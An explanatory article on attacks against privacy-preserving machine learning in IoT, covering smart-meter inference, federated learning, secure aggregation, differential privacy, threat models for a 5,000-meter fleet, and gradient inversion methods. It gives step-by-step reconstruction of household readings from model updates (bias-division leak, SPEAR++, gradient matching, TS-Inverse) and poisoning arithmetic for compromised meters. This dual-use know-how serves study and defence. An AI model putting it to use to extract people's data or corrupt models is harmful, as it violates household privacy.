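# Adversarial machine learning attacks on privacy-preserving AI in the Internet of Things

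## IoT data and the methods meant to keep it private

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of everyday and industrial devices that sense, compute a little and communicate over a network, such as electricity meters, fitness watches, doorbell cameras and vibration sensors on factory pumps. Companies and public bodies increasingly use the readings to train machine learning models that forecast power demand, estimate a wearer's health or recognise a visitor. Because the readings also describe people's lives at home and at work, engineers have developed privacy-preserving machine learning, a set of methods for training and running models without collecting the readings in unprotected form. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on learning systems and the defences against them. The two fields overlap when an attacker tries to break the privacy methods or uses the concealment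 they provide to corrupt the result.

### What the sensors record

A smart meter measures a building's electricity or gas use and sends the readings to the supplier. At the end of June 2026, Great Britain had over 42 million smart and advanced meters in homes and small businesses, and three quarters of its homes had a smart electricity meter (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, 2026, *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026*). In Ireland, more than 80% of households have a smart meter, which records only the total electricity used in each half hour. Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to work out from these readings which appliances each home had been running, in *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data*.

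The technique, known as non-intrusive load monitoring, is older than smart meters. George Hart described it in 1992. When an appliance switches on, a home's total power use rises by the amount the appliance draws, and a program can match the size and length of such steps to known appliances. Newer programs use neural networks to estimate one appliance's use from a series of total readings. Most published results rely on readings taken a few seconds apart. In *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy*, Zhang and Mustafa (2026) used minute-by-minute data to test six of these programs against a home battery that charges and discharges in imitation of real appliances. The battery cut the programs' F1 score, a measure of how well they detect that an appliance is on, by about 80%. The training objective in the main experiments did not include running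 costs, namely the price of electricity and wear on the battery.

Half-hourly meter readings hide many short uses of electricity, since a kettle or a hob can start and finish inside one interval. Large, long loads remain visible. Nanjundamurthy and colleagues looked for electric water heating as a sustained draw of 2.3 to 3.8 kW, and for car charging at a wall unit as blocks of 5 kW or more. Among 2,968 Irish meters they detected substantial car charging in 283, though they had no record of car ownership to check this against. For other uses, a short questionnaire about the household was more accurate than the meter data. In one test home, measured against the supplier's own app, the questionnaire estimated the shares of nine kinds of use with an average error of 3.34 percentage points, compared with 18.08 for the meter data alone and 3.17 for the two together. Half-hourly readings therefore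 protect privacy less than the meter-only error suggests, because utilities routinely collect answers to such questions.

Coarse readings can also indicate whether anyone is at home. Razavi, Gharipour and colleagues (2019), in *Occupancy detection of residential buildings using smart meter data*, analysed more than 5,000 households over 18 months and reported high predictive power for both current and future occupancy. Liang and Wang (2023), in *Hybrid Transformer-RNN Architecture for Household Occupancy Detection Using Low-Resolution Smart Meter Data*, reached an accuracy of nearly 92% from hourly averages, but that figure overstates how well the method works. The data came from five Swiss homes where somebody was in about 80% of the time, so always answering "at home" would have been about 80% accurate. The inputs also included voltage and phase shift, which a plain energy reading lacks.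 Finally, the researchers held back a tenth of the data at a time for testing, or about 45 days. Every home contributed at least 74 days, so the model was tested only on homes that were also in its training data.

The municipal utility in Sacramento, California, searched its customers' usage data for more than a decade to help police find cannabis growers. EFF, the digital-rights group that argued the case against the programme, reports that the searches covered all 650,000 customers, used hourly data to pick out certain consumption patterns and produced more than 33,000 tips. A county court held that the programme violated a state law on the confidentiality of usage data, but dismissed a separate claim under the California constitution. The searches involved no security breach, since the utility already held the data as part of its normal operations.

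Wearables record movement, pulse and sleep. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google on more than a trillion minutes of sensor data from five million people. They tested it on 35 prediction tasks with data from 13,985 people, covering heart and metabolic health, sleep disorders, mental health and lifestyle. Demographics alone predict some of these well, but the sensor model beat a demographics-only model on 24 of 30 tasks. *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025), a study of Apple users' data, reports that measures of gait and activity may help detect pregnancy.

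Removing names from such data does not make it anonymous. *Sharing digital health data responsibly* (Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar, 2026) cites the 2021 WristPrint study, in which researchers re-identified people with 96% accuracy from a single day of raw wrist motion. In related work on gait, fewer than ten steps were enough.

Cameras record faces, including those of passers-by who never agreed to be recorded. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (Zaman, Gauravaram and colleagues, 2026) reviews older remedies, including a technique that replaces each face with the average of several people's faces. This technique changes only the face, but Nebeker and colleagues note that a person's walk is also a reliable identifier in video.

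### Models, gradients and one round of federated learning

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. The smallest possible forecaster for a meter has one weight, w, and predicts the next reading as w × the last reading. If w is 1, the last reading x was 0.5 kWh and the next reading y was 0.4 kWh, the forecast is 0.5 kWh, which is 0.1 kWh too high.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the forecasts are, here the squared error (wx − y)², which is 0.01. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, here 2(wx − y)x, or 0.1. Training moves each weight a small step against the slope, so the new w is w − α × 0.1, where the learning rate α sets the size of the step. Repeating this over many readings lowers the loss. A neural network works the same way with thousands of weights arranged in layers, and its gradient has one entry per weight.

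Ordinarily all the readings sit in one place for this. In federated learning the devices train one shared model together and send changes to the model instead of their data. A central server usually runs the process, in rounds that Laidi, Merabtine and colleagues, in *Federated Learning in IoT Environments*, describe as follows:

1. The server picks a set of devices and sends them the current weights.
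2. Each device trains the model on its own readings.
3. Each device returns a model update, which is either its gradient or its changed weights.
4. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and begins the next round.

In the simplest version, each of k devices computes one gradient g on one batch of its data, and the server applies the average:

W′ = W − α · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

where W stands for the current weights and W′ for the next ones. In a common variant, federated averaging, each device takes several training steps before it replies, and the server typically gives devices with more data more say in the average. Other designs do without the server and let devices pass updates among themselves.

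The readings never leave the device, but the update depends on them. In the one-weight forecaster, the formula for the gradient includes x and y. Zaman and colleagues therefore treat federated learning as a way to keep data local that needs a second mechanism, such as secure aggregation or differential privacy, to guarantee privacy.

### A fleet of 5,000 meters

Take a utility with 5,000 smart meters. Each holds its home's half-hourly readings, and together the meters train a network that predicts the next 48 readings, one day, from the last 48. The design follows one of the models in Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *TS-Inverse*, who used half-hourly readings from London homes and a network of three fully connected layers with a hidden size of 64. In a fully connected layer every input feeds every output, and each output has one extra weight, its offset. The count is then:

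| Layer | Inputs and outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 48 to 64 | 48 × 64 + 64 = 3,136 |
| Second | 64 to 64 | 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 |
| Third | 64 to 48 | 64 × 48 + 48 = 3,120 |
| Total | | 10,416 |

At four bytes per weight, an update takes 41,664 bytes. The utility divides the fleet into 50 groups of 100 meters and receives the sum of each group's updates.

Saving bandwidth is often a reason to use federated learning for cameras, but not for these meters. A year of half-hourly readings at four bytes each takes up about 70 kB, which is less than two model updates. A meter that trains on a single example computes an update of 10,416 numbers from only 96 readings, the 48 inputs and the 48 that followed. The update is then much larger than the data behind it, so it may well contain enough information to reconstruct the readings.

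The example also assumes that the utility does not already collect the half-hourly readings for billing. If it does, federated learning hides nothing from the utility.

Researchers are studying federated forecasting on meters. *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids* (2025) uses meters for local training and a cloud service to combine the updates. The motive for this research is partly legal, since Meijer and colleagues interpret European data protection law as barring the pooling of household energy data for training.

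### What each method hides, and from whom

Ordinary encryption keeps an eavesdropper from reading an update in transit, but the receiving server decrypts it, and the timing and volume of the traffic can still reveal when a household is active. The methods below add different kinds of protection.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets a server learn the sum of the devices' updates without learning any individual update. It usually does this by adding random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose two meters want to contribute 0.3 and 0.5 for some weight. They agree on a secret random number, 7.1. One adds it and sends 7.4, and the other subtracts it and sends −6.6. Neither message is useful on its own, but they add up to 0.8, the sum of the original values. In a group of 100 meters, each meter shares masks with others, and real protocols use arithmetic that makes every masked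 value look uniformly random. This hides each home's update from the utility, but the sum is still exact, so the trained model is as informative as it would be without the masks.

An exact sum can give a home away. Whoever obtains the total for 100 homes and the total for 99 of them gets the last one by subtraction. Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to what the system releases, and it comes with a definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

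Pr(M(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D₂) ∈ S) + δ

Under this definition, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1, and almost 3,000 for ε = 8, so a large ε guarantees very little. Zaman and colleagues recommend a δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records, because a procedure that published each record outright with probability 1/n would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n and still expose one person per run on average. For 5,000 homes with one record each, δ should therefore be well under 0.0002.

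The protection differential privacy gives depends on what counts as a "record". If a record is one half-hourly meter reading, the guarantee covers each reading individually, and a home produces 17,520 of them a year. Protecting a household requires defining a record as everything its meter contributes, which takes far more noise for the same ε.

In the central form of differential privacy, a trusted party collects the exact data and adds noise before releasing the result. This hides individuals from people who see only the result, but those inside the trusted party can still see the exact data. For a count, such as how many of the 5,000 homes charge a car, one home can change the answer by at most 1. At ε = 1, the standard method (the Laplace mechanism) adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 homes. To train a model, the trainer limits the size of each contribution to the gradient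 and adds noise to the sum.

Under local differential privacy, each device adds noise to its report before sending it, so that the data stays hidden from the collector as well. The oldest method is randomised response, which survey researchers devised for embarrassing questions. At ε = 1, each meter gives the true answer about car charging with probability 0.73 and the false one otherwise, so no single answer is conclusive. The utility knows this probability and uses it to correct the total. For 5,000 homes, the corrected count has a standard deviation of about 68 homes, compared with 1.4 under central differential privacy at the same ε.

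Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data without decrypting it. In the Paillier scheme, multiplying two ciphertexts produces an encryption of the sum of the original numbers, so a server can add up 100 encrypted updates without reading any of them. Fully homomorphic schemes support arbitrary calculations and could in principle run a whole model on an encrypted reading, but they require much more computation. Anyone who holds the decryption key can still read the data, so the encryption does not keep it private from a utility that both runs the server and holds the key.

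Secure multi-party computation protocols let several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs to one another. One building block is secret sharing. For example, a meter with a reading of 12 picks a random number below 1,000, say 905, and sends it to one server. It sends 107 to a second server under different management, because 905 + 107 equals 12 modulo 1,000. Each server adds up its shares from all the meters, and only the two totals together give the meters' total consumption. The readings stay hidden from both operators as long as they do not pool their shares. Secure aggregation is a specialised form of secure multi-party computation. General protocols can compute much more than sums, but they require the parties to exchange many messages, especially for the non-linear steps common in neural networks.

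A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and its operator. Intel SGX and AMD SEV are the best-known examples. Data arrives encrypted and is decrypted only for the code inside the isolated part. Before sending data, a meter can request attestation, which is signed proof from the hardware of which program is running there. This hides the data from the cloud company and its system administrators, and runs closer to ordinary speeds than computing on encrypted data does. However, users must trust the chip's maker. Zaman and colleagues add that secure memory is limited and that side channels, such as timing or power use, have leaked data from these environments.

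Split inference divides a trained model between the device, which runs the first layers, and the cloud, which runs the rest. A doorbell camera, for example, would keep the picture and send the intermediate values its layers compute from it. This keeps the raw picture from the cloud operator and the model's later layers from the camera's owner, but it provides no formal privacy guarantee. How much information about the picture remains in the intermediate values depends on the network and where the designer splits it.

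Designers often combine these methods because they hide different things. Encryption, secret sharing and isolated hardware protect the inputs during computation, but only differential privacy limits what the output reveals. How well each method works also depends on whether the attacker just observes, deviates from the protocol or controls some of the devices.

### How small devices differ from a data centre

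Most of these methods were developed for servers and phones. Data-centre machines have ample memory, stay on and communicate over fast links. Many IoT devices have only kilobytes of memory, and training even the small forecaster requires storing 42 kB of weights, a gradient of the same size and the intermediate values of the calculation. Fully connected networks appeal to designers of federated forecasting partly because, as Meijer and colleagues observe, these networks can train on weaker hardware. Long-range, low-power radio links are also slow. At one kilobit per second, a single update would occupy the channel for five and a half minutes.

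An electricity meter draws on mains power, but a gas meter runs for years on a battery and sleeps most of the time, which makes it difficult to use in protocols that need a group of devices to act together. If one of the 100 meters agrees on its masks and then drops out, the masks it shared with the others no longer cancel, and the sum is noise until the protocol corrects it.

The data is also very uneven. A hospital in federated learning contributes the records of many patients, whereas a smart meter contributes those of one household, with its own hours, habits and heating. Rahman, Moriano and Khan (2025), in *Electrical Load Forecasting over Multihop Smart Metering Networks with Federated Learning*, regard this imbalance as a main obstacle to good shared forecasts and train a personalised model for each meter instead. The imbalance also affects privacy, because each meter's update is about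 a single household. It creates a security problem too, since an honest meter in an unusual home can look much like one that somebody has tampered with.

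## Listing the attackers and what each can see or change

A threat model is a written list of the attackers that a system must withstand, stating what each can see, change and want. Engineers need one before testing, because a test result holds only for the attacker that the testers assumed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), an edition of that taxonomy, describes how stronger attacks repeatedly broke defences that researchers had tested on weak attackers. One team got past 13 published defences by designing attacks specifically for them.

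### What a threat model states

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks on predictive models, such as the meter forecaster, by stage, goal, capability and knowledge. The stage is either training or deployment. The goal may be to make the system unusable (an availability attack), make it produce wrong outputs (an integrity attack), or extract the training data or the model (a privacy attack).

The capabilities include control of the training data, the model, the source code and the inputs to the finished model, and the ability to query the model. The taxonomy also marks attacks in which the attacker cannot choose the labels, which are the correct answers the model learns from. This restriction rarely applies to a forecasting meter, because its labels are its own later readings, and whoever controls the meter also controls those.

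White-box attackers know everything about the system, including the training data, while black-box attackers know almost nothing and can only send queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, but in federated learning the server sends every device the current weights, so any participant who can read the device's memory is at least a gray-box attacker.

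Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of research, add the attacker's budget, such as the number of queries, the computing power and the permitted changes to an input. A threat model also needs a criterion for success. An entry for the meter fleet might read:

The utility's server follows the protocol. It can see the model and the sum of the updates from each group of 100 meters, and it has a month of data-centre time for the attack. The attack succeeds if it recovers one household's 48 readings for a day with an average error below 0.1 kWh.

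### Six positions an attacker can hold

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. In plain federated learning, it sees every device's update in every round. An employee who reads the server's logs, or an intruder who copies them, sees the same updates. Since this attacker changes nothing, the devices cannot detect it.

A malicious server also departs from the protocol. It can send manipulated weights, send different weights to different devices, choose which devices take part in a round, or fill a group with fake participants. The usual aim is still to get the data. A small device can do little to check whether the weights it receives are genuine.

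A compromised device is a real device that an attacker controls or a fake one that the attacker has enrolled. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many participants, among the threats to federated training. Through a compromised device, the attacker can see the shared model and the device's own sensor data. The attacker can also falsify the device's readings or send any update, usually to make the model give wrong outputs.

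A fellow participant trains honestly but studies the shared model for traces of other people's data. In the simplest version of federated learning, a participant who knows the number of devices k and the learning rate α can work backwards from the current weights W and the next ones W′:

sum of the others' gradients = k · (W − W′) / α − own gradient

With two participants, this gives the other's gradient exactly, while with 5,000 it gives a sum over 4,999 homes. Secure aggregation doesn't affect this calculation, which uses only the models the server sends to everyone.

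An outsider can only query the finished model, choosing the inputs and seeing the answers. This attacker may want to copy the model, learn about its training data or get a wrong answer to a particular input. Someone who holds a printed pattern up to a camera also controls an input, even without access to the software.

Finally, an attacker may have physical access to a device because they stole it, bought it second-hand or already own it. They can try to read its storage and replace its software, which would make it a compromised device. *Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how attackers can also infer a model's structure and weights from a chip's energy use, timing and electromagnetic emissions.

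These attackers can work together. For example, a server that controls some of the devices can subtract those devices' updates from a group's sum. A threat model should therefore state the largest coalition the system must withstand.

### Where each attack occurs

NIST's division into training and deployment is too coarse for a federated system, where several parties handle the data between the sensor and the finished model. Four stages fit better:

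- During training on the device, an attacker can use poisoning, which corrupts training data, updates or reports in order to change the result. A backdoor is poisoning that makes the model misbehave only on inputs that carry a chosen trigger.
- During aggregation, compromised devices can send poisoned updates. The server, for its part, can attempt gradient inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model update.
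- After release of the model, membership inference decides from its behaviour whether a given record was in the training data. Property inference estimates a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of homes with electric heating.
- During inference, when the model is in use, an evasion attack alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. Model extraction copies the model from its answers or from physical traces of its computation. An energy-latency attack sends inputs that are unusually costly to process, which could drain a battery.

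In their NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues limit the privacy category to leaks from deployed models, so it excludes a server that inverts updates during training. Their list of attacker capabilities also omits reading individual updates and physically possessing a device, although they mention physical side channels under model extraction. An IoT threat model that follows only the NIST categories would therefore miss the main privacy risk of federated learning.

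### What each guarantee leaves uncovered

The table compares the privacy methods against four kinds of attacker. "None" means the method's guarantee does not cover that attacker, even if the method happens to make the attack harder.

| Method | Server operator | Compromised device | Outsider querying the model | Person holding a device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning alone | Hides raw readings but exposes each update | None | None | None |
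| Secure aggregation | Hides single updates but exposes the sum; a malicious server may get round it | None; also hides who sent a bad update | None | None |
| Central differential privacy | None against the trusted party that adds the noise | Partial, if that party limits the size of each contribution | Limits what the model reveals about one record | None |
| Local differential privacy | Limits what each report reveals | None; a device can ignore the noise rule | Limits what results reveal about one report | None; the device holds exact readings |
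| Homomorphic encryption | Hides inputs, unless the operator has the key | None; also hides bad inputs | None | None |
| Secure multi-party computation | Hides inputs, unless too many parties collude | None against false inputs | None | None |
| Trusted execution environment | Hides data from the operator, if the chip is sound and the attested code is safe | None against false sensor readings | None | Partial, if the device has one; side channels remain |
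| Split inference | No formal guarantee | None | None | None; the first layers are on the device |

Most of the methods do nothing about dishonest inputs. Secure aggregation adds up whatever the devices send, and it prevents the server from looking for odd updates, which is its easiest check. Vassilev and colleagues note that even when a model is trained under encryption, attackers may still extract private data by querying it.

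Differential privacy is the exception in the outsider column, but it protects only individual records. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, and the taxonomy cites studies in which it failed to stop property inference. It can weaken poisoning somewhat, but usually makes the model less accurate.

Attestation checks a device's software but not whether its readings are true, because someone can bypass a meter's wiring or heat a thermometer without changing the software.

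### Evidence that attackers hold these positions

Attackers take over IoT devices in bulk. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March that US, Canadian and German authorities had dismantled the infrastructure behind four botnets, or networks of hijacked machines. The botnets had compromised more than three million devices, such as routers and web cameras. Their operators used them to flood targets with traffic, at about 30 terabits per second in some attacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*.

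Missing updates help explain why devices remain exposed. *Smart TVs can harbor unpatched security flaws and track what you watch* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a study by the security company Bitdefender, which found that household electronics often stay in use for five to ten years but may receive security updates for only two to four. Bitdefender analysed data from about 10.4 million home routers between January and September 2026 and counted 4.85 billion port scans (automated searches for open services) and 466.6 million attempts to guess passwords. These figures overstate the danger to sensors, because a scan does not mean that anyone broke in, and about 455 million of the guesses targeted a remote-access service common on Windows computers.

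Metering equipment has serious flaws too. In *Iskra iHUB and iHUB Lite* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that a remote attacker without credentials could reconfigure all versions of these gateways, which collect data from smart meters, and update their firmware. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-1840 Detail* describes a similar lack of authentication in the web interface of Aclara's Metrum Cellular equipment. Neither notice reports an actual attack on meters.

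Cox (2026), in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software*, describes the clearest recent case of an attacker holding the hardware. Hackers removed a street camera made by the US company Flock Safety, which reads number plates, and copied nearly all of its storage. They found an encryption key stored on the device alongside the data and used it to unlock videos of thousands of vehicle detections, but much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive*, a former Secret Service cybercrime expert said that the theft did not appear to have compromised the company's wider cloud network.

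None of these cases was an attack on a learning system. The botnets generated traffic, and the camera hackers took recordings and software. Attacks on learning systems do occur outside research, however, and Vassilev and colleagues document several:

- The identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures.
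- Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring.
- Attackers sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted misleading samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software.

None of the real-world incidents in the taxonomy involved an IoT device or federated learning. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the small number of poisoning cases to the difficulty of gaining control over training. Federated learning removes much of this difficulty because every device takes part in training. The lack of reported cases is also weak evidence of safety, since secure aggregation would hide a bad update from the people best placed to report it.

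### The meter fleet with 50 compromised devices

Suppose an attacker controls 50 of the 5,000 meters, or 1%. The utility uses federated learning and secure aggregation in groups of 100, and has not yet added any noise.

| Attacker | Sees | Can change | Probably wants | What secure aggregation leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious utility server | The model and 50 group sums per round | Nothing | One home's readings | Whatever the sums reveal |
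| Malicious utility server | The same, in response to weights of its choice | The weights and the make-up of the groups | One home's readings | Manipulated weights and rigged groups |
| 50 compromised meters | The model and their own readings | Their readings and updates | Wrong forecasts | False updates of any size |
| Curious household | Each round's model | Nothing | Other homes' readings | Changes in the model between rounds |
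| Outsider | Forecasts for chosen inputs | The inputs | A copy of the model, or facts about its training data | Everything the model reveals |
| Thief with one meter | Readings, keys and weights that the meter fails to protect | The meter's software | That home's data, or a way into the fleet | Everything stored on the meter |

If the utility assigns meters to groups at random, each group contains one compromised meter on average. About 32 of the 50 groups contain at least one, and usually no group has more than four. Each update counts for 1% of its group's average, so to raise the average for one weight by 0.5, a compromised meter adds 50 to its own value. Vassilev and colleagues observe that degrading a federated model for everyone usually takes a large share of the devices, but one meter is enough if the server accepts updates of any size.

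An attacker who can influence the grouping could put all 50 compromised meters in one group, where they would make up half of the members. If these meters also colluded with the server, they could subtract their own updates from the group's total and obtain the sum of the other 50 homes' updates. Isolating a single home this way would take 99 colluding meters in its group, more than this attacker has. A server that could enrol fake meters would not face that limit.

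The 1% figure is an assumption, and real compromises may be far less evenly spread. Meters of the same model run the same software, and many may report through the same gateway. A flaw like the one in the Iskra gateways could expose every meter connected to an affected gateway, so the utility should also test what happens when an attacker controls all the meters that share a model or gateway.

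## Testing whether a single device's update reveals its data

Without secure aggregation, an honest-but-curious server can use gradient inversion to try to reconstruct a home's readings from its meter's update. The result can range from an exact copy to noise, depending on the neural network, the number of examples used to compute the update and the attack method.

### An exact leak from a layer with an offset

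The one-weight forecaster described earlier had a gradient, 2(wx − y)x, of 0.1. The server cannot recover the last reading x from that number alone, because many pairs of x and y produce it. If the forecaster also has an offset b, so that it predicts wx + b, the update contains a second number, the slope of the loss with respect to b, which is 2(wx + b − y). With the earlier values and b = 0, this is 0.2. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 kWh, the exact last reading. Because the server knows w and b, it can also calculate the next reading y by subtracting half the second number from the prediction, which gives 0.5 − 0.2 / 2 = 0.4 kWh.

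The same division works for any fully connected layer with offsets. Output i of such a layer is zᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + bᵢ. If δᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to zᵢ, then

gradient for weight wᵢⱼ = δᵢ · xⱼ

gradient for offset bᵢ = δᵢ

and the first divided by the second is xⱼ, whatever layers come afterwards. For example, if one output has the weight gradient (0.15, 0.6) and the offset gradient 0.5, the input was (0.15 / 0.5, 0.6 / 0.5) = (0.3, 1.2). The division fails only where δᵢ is zero. This often happens with ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero and so switches some outputs off.

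The meter network feeds 48 readings straight into a layer with 64 outputs. An update from a single example therefore contains up to 64 copies of the readings, and the server needs only one. It can then run the model on those readings to get the forecast ŷ and use the last layer's offsets to find the 48 readings that followed. For a loss that averages the squared error over N outputs, Meijer and colleagues derive

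y = ŷ − (N / 2) · (offset gradient)

If N = 48, the forecast is 0.50 kWh and the offset gradient is 0.005, then the home used 0.50 − 24 × 0.005 = 0.38 kWh.

Taking several training steps on the same example x does not hide it under plain gradient descent. Each step changes a row of first-layer weights by some multiple of x and the row's offset by the same multiple, so dividing the total weight change by the total offset change still gives x. Optimisers that rescale each entry separately, such as Adam, do not preserve this exact ratio.

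Image networks usually begin with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights across the image. Each entry of its gradient sums contributions from many positions, so division does not recover the pixels. At a later fully connected layer, division recovers only that layer's input, a set of intermediate values.

### What a batch hides

Devices usually compute a gradient over a batch of several examples, which averages the examples' gradients. Suppose a second example has the input (0.7, 0.4) and, for the same output, a δ of 0.3. The weight gradients of the two examples are (0.15, 0.6) and (0.21, 0.12). They add up to (0.36, 0.72), and the offset gradients add up to 0.8. The division now gives (0.45, 0.9), which is neither input. It is a mixture with weights of 5/8 and 3/8, the two examples' shares of the total δ:

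(δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂) / (δ₁ + δ₂)

If one δ is negative, the mixture can even contain negative readings.

A mixture gives limited protection because each of the layer's outputs mixes the same examples in different proportions. *SPEAR++* (2025) describes an attack that separates them. The layer's weight gradient is the product of two matrices, one holding every δ and the other holding every input. The server receives only the product, which infinitely many pairs of matrices could produce. With ReLU, about half the entries in the true δ matrix are exactly zero, which rarely happens in a wrong one, so the attack searches for the pair whose δ matrix has the most zeros. An earlier version's running time grew exponentially with batch size and was already impractically long at 24 examples.

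The new search recovered small colour pictures almost perfectly from much larger batches, as long as the first layer was wide enough:

| Outputs in the first layer | Pictures in the batch | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |

The experiments did not test a layer as narrow as the meter network's, which has 64 outputs, but the pattern suggests that batches of a few examples would be at risk. Longer local training did not reliably prevent the attack. When devices made 15 passes over 150 pictures in mini-batches of 30, the attack still recovered 92% of the batches, under a looser standard that accepts very good but imperfect copies.

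### Gradient matching

If the layer has no such zeros, or the network starts with something other than a fully connected layer, an attacker can search for data that would have produced the update. Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han introduced this method, gradient matching, in 2019. The attacker

1. makes up random inputs x′ and targets y′,
2. computes the gradient they would produce on the current model,
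3. measures its distance from the real update g, and
4. adjusts x′ and y′ slightly to shrink the distance, then repeats from step 2 several thousand times.

As a formula, the attacker looks for the x′ and y′ that minimise

D(∇L(x′, y′), g) + λ · R(x′)

where ∇L(x′, y′) is the made-up data's gradient, D is the distance and R is a prior, a penalty for data that looks implausible. The number λ sets how much the prior counts. Priors matter because many different inputs can produce nearly the same gradient, and the penalty steers the search towards realistic ones.

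Attack design choices that suit photographs can fail on meter data. A common prior for photographs penalises differences between neighbouring pixels because most pictures are smooth, but household consumption jumps when someone switches on a kettle. Meijer and colleagues found that even a light penalty of this kind on the inputs raised the error in recovering them about tenfold on one electricity dataset. Many image attacks also use cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two gradients. Those attacks recovered the input readings well but got the targets badly wrong, because the targets also depend on the gradient's size.

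### Load forecasts on London meters

TS-Inverse, an attack that Meijer and colleagues built for forecasting models, compares the two gradients by adding up their absolute differences, which takes their size into account. Its priors favour readings that repeat after a fixed period or follow a straight trend. The server also trains a network on similar data to predict from the update plausible upper and lower limits for each reading.

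The researchers tested it on three electricity datasets and one of air quality. The forecasting models were a fully connected network, a convolutional one, a temporal convolutional network (a deeper design for sequences) and two recurrent networks. Their error measure is the average over all readings of

2 · |true − recovered| / (|true| + |recovered|)

which runs from 0 for a perfect copy to 2. A recovered value of 0.37 kWh for a true 0.30 scores 0.21, and 0.68 for the same reading scores 0.78.

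For London smart meters and updates from a single example, the fully connected network leaked everything, with errors below 0.00001 for both the inputs and the targets. It did not take a new attack to do this, since a version of the 2019 method already got the inputs to within 0.004. The temporal convolutional network was harder to invert, partly because it uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training without telling the server which. The researchers varied its batch size in a test without priors:

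| Examples in the batch | Error in the 48 inputs | Error in the 48 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.000002 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

The recovered targets are nearly exact at batch size one because the attack computes them with the formula for the last layer, which works only for a single example. With two examples, the attack still recovers the day's overall pattern, but with four it mostly fails.

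These averages come from only three runs each, and at batch size four the standard deviations were 0.34 and 0.45. Averaging only two of those runs gives 0.60 for the inputs instead of 0.78. Priors could improve the attack at that size, but on the London data only one of the four strengths tested for the repetition prior helped, lowering the two-run average from 0.60 to 0.47. The other three made the attack worse. An attacker would first have to find the right strength using data from other homes.

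Recurrent networks leaked less. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) reads the 48 values one at a time and keeps a running summary, while learned gates control how much of the old summary to overwrite. Meijer and colleagues attribute the lower leakage to this overwriting, because many different sequences can lead to the same summary. A GRU also reuses its weights at every step, so a single example's gradient is a sum of 48 contributions. Reusing weights alone doesn't prevent leakage, though, because the ordinary convolutional network also reuses its weights and leaked almost everything.

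Updates from a GRU with a fully connected output layer still revealed the targets. Updates from a GRU with recurrent layers throughout prevented detailed reconstruction but still revealed the trend. Both results come from plotted examples of single-example updates, without error values, so they support using a GRU only as an extra precaution.

### Why images are a different case

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion for images in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. In their 2026 revision, they call reconstruction by gradient matching improbable for modern image classifiers and object detectors in realistic configurations, even when an update comes from a single picture. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated learning software, but others can check the methods,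 and the team made a serious effort to strengthen the attack.

One improvement exploits batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales values by their mean and spread in the current batch. Devices often send the server running averages of both along with the weights. By default, the new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's own value, so the server can calculate the batch's mean exactly as 10 × new − 9 × old. Not sending the averages closes this leak, but the researchers found that an attacker can partly replace them with statistics from similar pictures.

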